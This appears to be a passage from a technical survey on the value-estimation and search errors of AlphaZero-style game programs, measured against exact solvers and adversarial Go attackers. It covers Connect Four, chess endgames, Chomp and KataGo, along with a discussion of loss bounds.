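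With search, the program quickly learned to play optimally, but its value network was still badly wrong in some positions. The squared error, which can be at most 4, was above 3 in about 4 per cent of positions and above 3.5 in some of them. A squared error above 3.5 in a won position means that the network valued it below −0.87. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited.

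With ε_v = 1.87 and five decisions, the loss bound is 18.7, but no policy can lose more than 2. The program could still play well, probably because its search often reached finished games and seldom relied on the badly valued positions.

A perfect opponent is not the hardest test, however, because the program never faces positions that arise only after an opponent's mistake. Many of these positions are rare in training.

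Grupen and colleagues also found positions where the prior favoured a winning move while the value output predicted a loss. AlphaZero's training does not require the two outputs to agree. Under their remedy, VISA-VIS, the program chooses some moves during training by the network's values for the next positions instead of by visit counts. With each stored position, it also stores the rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy whose estimated value differs most from the original's. VISA-VIS reduced the share of positions with squared errors above 3 to 0.6 per cent. Starting training games from random positions almost eliminated such errors, but the researchers say this does not scale to more complex games.

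In larger games, the researchers looked for errors by making a trained AlphaZero program play its least likely moves against itself for 100,000 games. They collected endgame positions with squared errors above 1, which means the network favoured the wrong player. They found 10,241 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four, with average squared errors of 2.63 and 2.36. VISA-VIS reduced these averages to 1.20 and 1.29. The comparison somewhat favours VISA-VIS, because the researchers selected the positions for AlphaZero's errors.

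### Chess endgames

Endgame tablebases give the perfect-play result of every chess position with few pieces. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used them to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The table gives the total mistakes across six four-piece endgames, which together have 20.6 million positions.

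| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, early in training | 2,061,880 | 171,936 |
| Strong | 47,581 | 714 |

The strong network with search made one mistake in about 29,000 positions, and none in the three-piece endgames. In the queen-against-rook endgame, the remaining mistakes occurred only when mate was many moves away.

Even this network had large value errors. In one position, it valued the position after a drawing move at 0.91 and the one after a winning move at 0.85. The search chose a winning move only after about 12,000 simulations. Since a draw is worth 0, the error after the drawing move was 0.91, well above 1/2, the limit below which exhaustive search is guaranteed never to give away a win or a draw. In another position, the prior gave the winning move a slightly higher probability, but the network valued the position after it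 at only 0.11, compared with 0.15 after a drawing move. The search played the drawing move at up to 1,600 simulations and settled on the winning move at about 2,700.

A move that keeps the win counts as correct even if it makes no progress, so the test does not show that the program would go on to win from a won position.

### Nim, Chomp and Connect Four

Some games have exact solutions that are hard for a network to learn. In Nim, players take counters from one heap at a time, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The player to move is lost exactly when the heap sizes, written in binary, have an even number of 1s in every position, so adding or removing one counter can change who wins. Zhou and Riis, in *Impartial Games* (2022), presented games of this kind as a challenge for AlphaZero-style learning. They also showed chess positions in which similar parity problems made it difficult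 for Leela Chess Zero to find the winning move.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tested AlphaZero on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, each move removes a square from a grid together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top left square loses. For each game and board size, the paper checked 60 self-play games against an exact solver. Every self-play game had at least one mistake.

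The program chose a winning move in 61 per cent of won positions on 9×10 Chomp boards and 47 per cent on 10×11 boards. On both sizes, its first move gave away the win in every game. On square boards, it matched the solver in every won position of the recorded games. Square boards have a simple winning strategy, which is to leave one row and one column of equal length and then mirror the opponent.

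In Connect Four, 79 per cent of the program's moves matched the solver's. This figure understates how often the program kept the right result, because the solver ranks quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones, so a slower win also counts as a mistake. But many mistakes changed the result. In 117 of the 814 positions that were lost for the player to move, that player went on to win. Training on such a game teaches the network to value a lost position as a win (+1) instead of a loss (−1), an error of 2.

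Riis proposed in 2024 that a network for Nim should see several recent positions instead of one. Kong and colleagues tried this on Chomp, and it didn't help. Adding the solver's best moves to the training targets helped much more. On the 10×11 board the program then played all 60 games perfectly, but from random positions it found a winning move in only 29 of 35. On the 9×10 board it found a winning move in all 34 random positions, but played only 34 of 60 games perfectly. With 34 random positions and no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. In Connect Four the share of matching moves rose to 85 per cent, but the program still didn't play a perfect game.

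### Go endgames

Full-size Go is unsolved, but an exact solver exists for endgames that split into separate areas. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used this solver to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which extends the AlphaZero method. On 22 difficult puzzles, KataGo's strong network found a correct move in 58 per cent without search and 74 per cent with 100 simulations. With more simulations, up to 102,400, the success rate rose and then fell, another case of more search lowering the quality of play.

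In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo still gave every move a win probability below 40 per cent after more than 200,000 simulations, and it ranked a losing move first. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its value for the winning move was too low by more than 1.2, even after the search had averaged many evaluations. On an easier set of puzzles, KataGo played against the solver with 500 simulations per move and kept the win in 90.8 per cent of games.

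### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

An attacker can search for value errors in positions that no solver covers. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker could query KataGo's network during its own search. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

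The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, a superhuman setting. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it into a type of position that KataGo evaluates incorrectly. A human expert learned the method from the game records and used it to beat several strong programs.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won 82 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used a million simulations per move and 72 per cent of 50 games when it used 10 million. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations. Each was the last position in its game from which KataGo could still have won. With a billion simulations, KataGo chose a losing move in all five. A tester who estimated search error in these positions by comparing a million simulations with a billion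 could have found almost none, even though the move KataGo played turned a win into a loss.

During these games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before it lost a large group of stones. It had usually made the decisive mistake several moves earlier. Between that mistake and the loss of the group, its value for a lost position could be +0.98 when the true value was −1, an error of 1.98 out of a possible 2.

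The win rate also gives a lower limit on KataGo's loss. Winning 2.7 per cent of games means an average result of −0.946. Under rules without draws, perfect play wins for one of the two colours. If KataGo played each colour in half of the games, its average with the winning colour was at most −0.892, because its average with the other colour was at least −1. Perfect play with the winning colour would have given +1, so KataGo's loss was at least about 1.89 out of 2, apart from sampling error. Any correct upper bound on the loss of this version of KataGo must therefore be close to 2.

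Later defences made attacks harder without preventing them. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations, but further training let the attacker win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. The table shows results for attackers trained against each version, including figures for December 2023 from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI.

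| Version of the Go program | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
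| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the table does not rank the defences exactly. Most of the successful attacks were variants of the original one, and humans can easily defend against them. Changing the network design did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause. Training on known attacks reduces the value error in similar positions but does not bound it elsewhere.

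### When the environment changes

Error measurements apply only to the environment in which they were made. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025, *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*) trained AlphaZero in 8×8 mazes with two walls, each with a gap, and then moved the gaps. The search used an exact model of the new maze, so only the network was out of date.

When both gaps moved, standard AlphaZero mostly failed to reach the goal, and a larger search budget hardly helped. The network still assigned high values to the squares near the old gap. Bumping into the closed wall carried no penalty, so only discounting lowered the estimate, and with γ = 0.95, halving the estimate takes 14 bumps.

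The modified search sets the exploration bonus to zero, keeps part of the search tree from one move to the next, and prevents loops by removing any action that returns to a state already on the current path. It was nearly optimal even with a small search budget. Preventing loops mattered most, since without this change the score fell to almost zero at every budget tested. So far, the method has been shown to work only in small deterministic mazes, and the proof of convergence no longer applies once the exploration bonus is removed.

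### Training from misjudged positions

If the largest errors are in rarely visited positions, training can start more games there. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chooses starting positions by their regret. A position's regret is the squared difference between the search's values and the game's final result, averaged over the rest of the game. A second pair of network outputs estimates regret for positions that the search examined but the game did not reach. In the main experiments, half of the training games started from a stored set of 100 high-regret positions.

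Across 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, this method added an average of 77 Elo points compared with AlphaZero. Further training with the method also raised a strong 9×9 Go program's win rate against KataGo from 69.3 to 78.2 per cent, while further training with ordinary AlphaZero raised it to only 70.2 per cent.

In 9×9 Go, the average regret of stored positions fell from 0.655 when they entered the set to 0.296 when they left it. Part of this drop may be chance, because a position selected for one surprising result tends to look less surprising the next time.

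Regret also differs from value error because it compares the search's values with the result of the program's own play, not with V*. Suppose a position is lost, but the program values it as won and the copy playing the other side fails to exploit the mistake. The game then ends in a win, and the regret is close to zero. The method can therefore miss errors that both sides share, the kind that KataGo's attackers exploited.

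### Assessment of a small MDP

Suppose a program searches 10 steps ahead with an exact simulator in an MDP with rewards between 0 and 1 and discount factor γ = 0.9. No policy's value can be more than 10 below the optimal value in this MDP.

| Quantity | Value | How to establish it | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value error ε_v | 0.1 | Compute V* by value iteration and compare it with V̂ in every state | 2 × 0.9^10 × 0.1 / 0.1 ≈ 0.70 |
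| Search error ε_s | 0.01 | Compare the chosen action with exhaustive search to depth 10 in every state | 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.10 |
| Loss bound | | | about 0.80 out of 10 |

The bound is informative. The program also chooses an optimal action in any state whose action gap is above 0.08, so its loss is zero if every state's gap is above 0.08.

If MCTS breaks ties at random or adds noise, ε_s may occasionally exceed its limit. A failure probability of 0.001 per decision raises the bound to about 0.90. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability in one state is no higher than 0.001, the tester needs about 3,000 searches from that state without a failure.

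In an MDP this small, the tester can also compute the policy's value directly and compare it with V*. This gives the actual loss, which may be far below 0.80.

### Assessment of 19×19 Go

Suppose a program like KataGo selects moves by PUCT with 400 simulations and no discounting. Each player makes about 75 decisions, and the largest possible loss is 2.

| Guarantee | Unmet or unverified assumption | Result |
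|---|---|---|
| Loss bound from ε_v and ε_s, against any opponent | No known limit on ε_s for PUCT; ε_v unverified, and close to 2 in KataGo's lost games | Vacuous: even ε_v = 0.1 and no search error give 15 |
| Loss bound from average error | Nobody knows how much more often play reaches the misjudged positions than training did | No finite bound |
| Optimal moves because errors are below half the action gap | ε_v must be below 1 at every leaf, even without search error | Condition fails for the tested versions of KataGo |
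| Root value converges at a rate of 1/√n | Requires γ below 1, a fixed search depth, a different bonus and no ties | Does not apply |
| Search finds a best move in the limit | Requires unlimited simulations and a prior above zero for every move | No bound for 400 simulations |
| Search plays no worse than the network alone | Action values must be within 1/75 of those for the network's own policy, which is unverified | Vacuous at any larger error |
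| Levin tree search finds a solution within a known number of steps | Requires a single agent and a different search | Does not apply |
| Training converges to optimal play | Self-play must visit every position that matters, and fitting errors must stay limited | No theorem for deep networks |

The results on policy improvement also do not show that search plays at least as well as the network alone. The known bound on how far visit counts can differ from an improved policy is too loose to show this at 400 simulations, and the proof for Gumbel AlphaZero's search requires exact action values.
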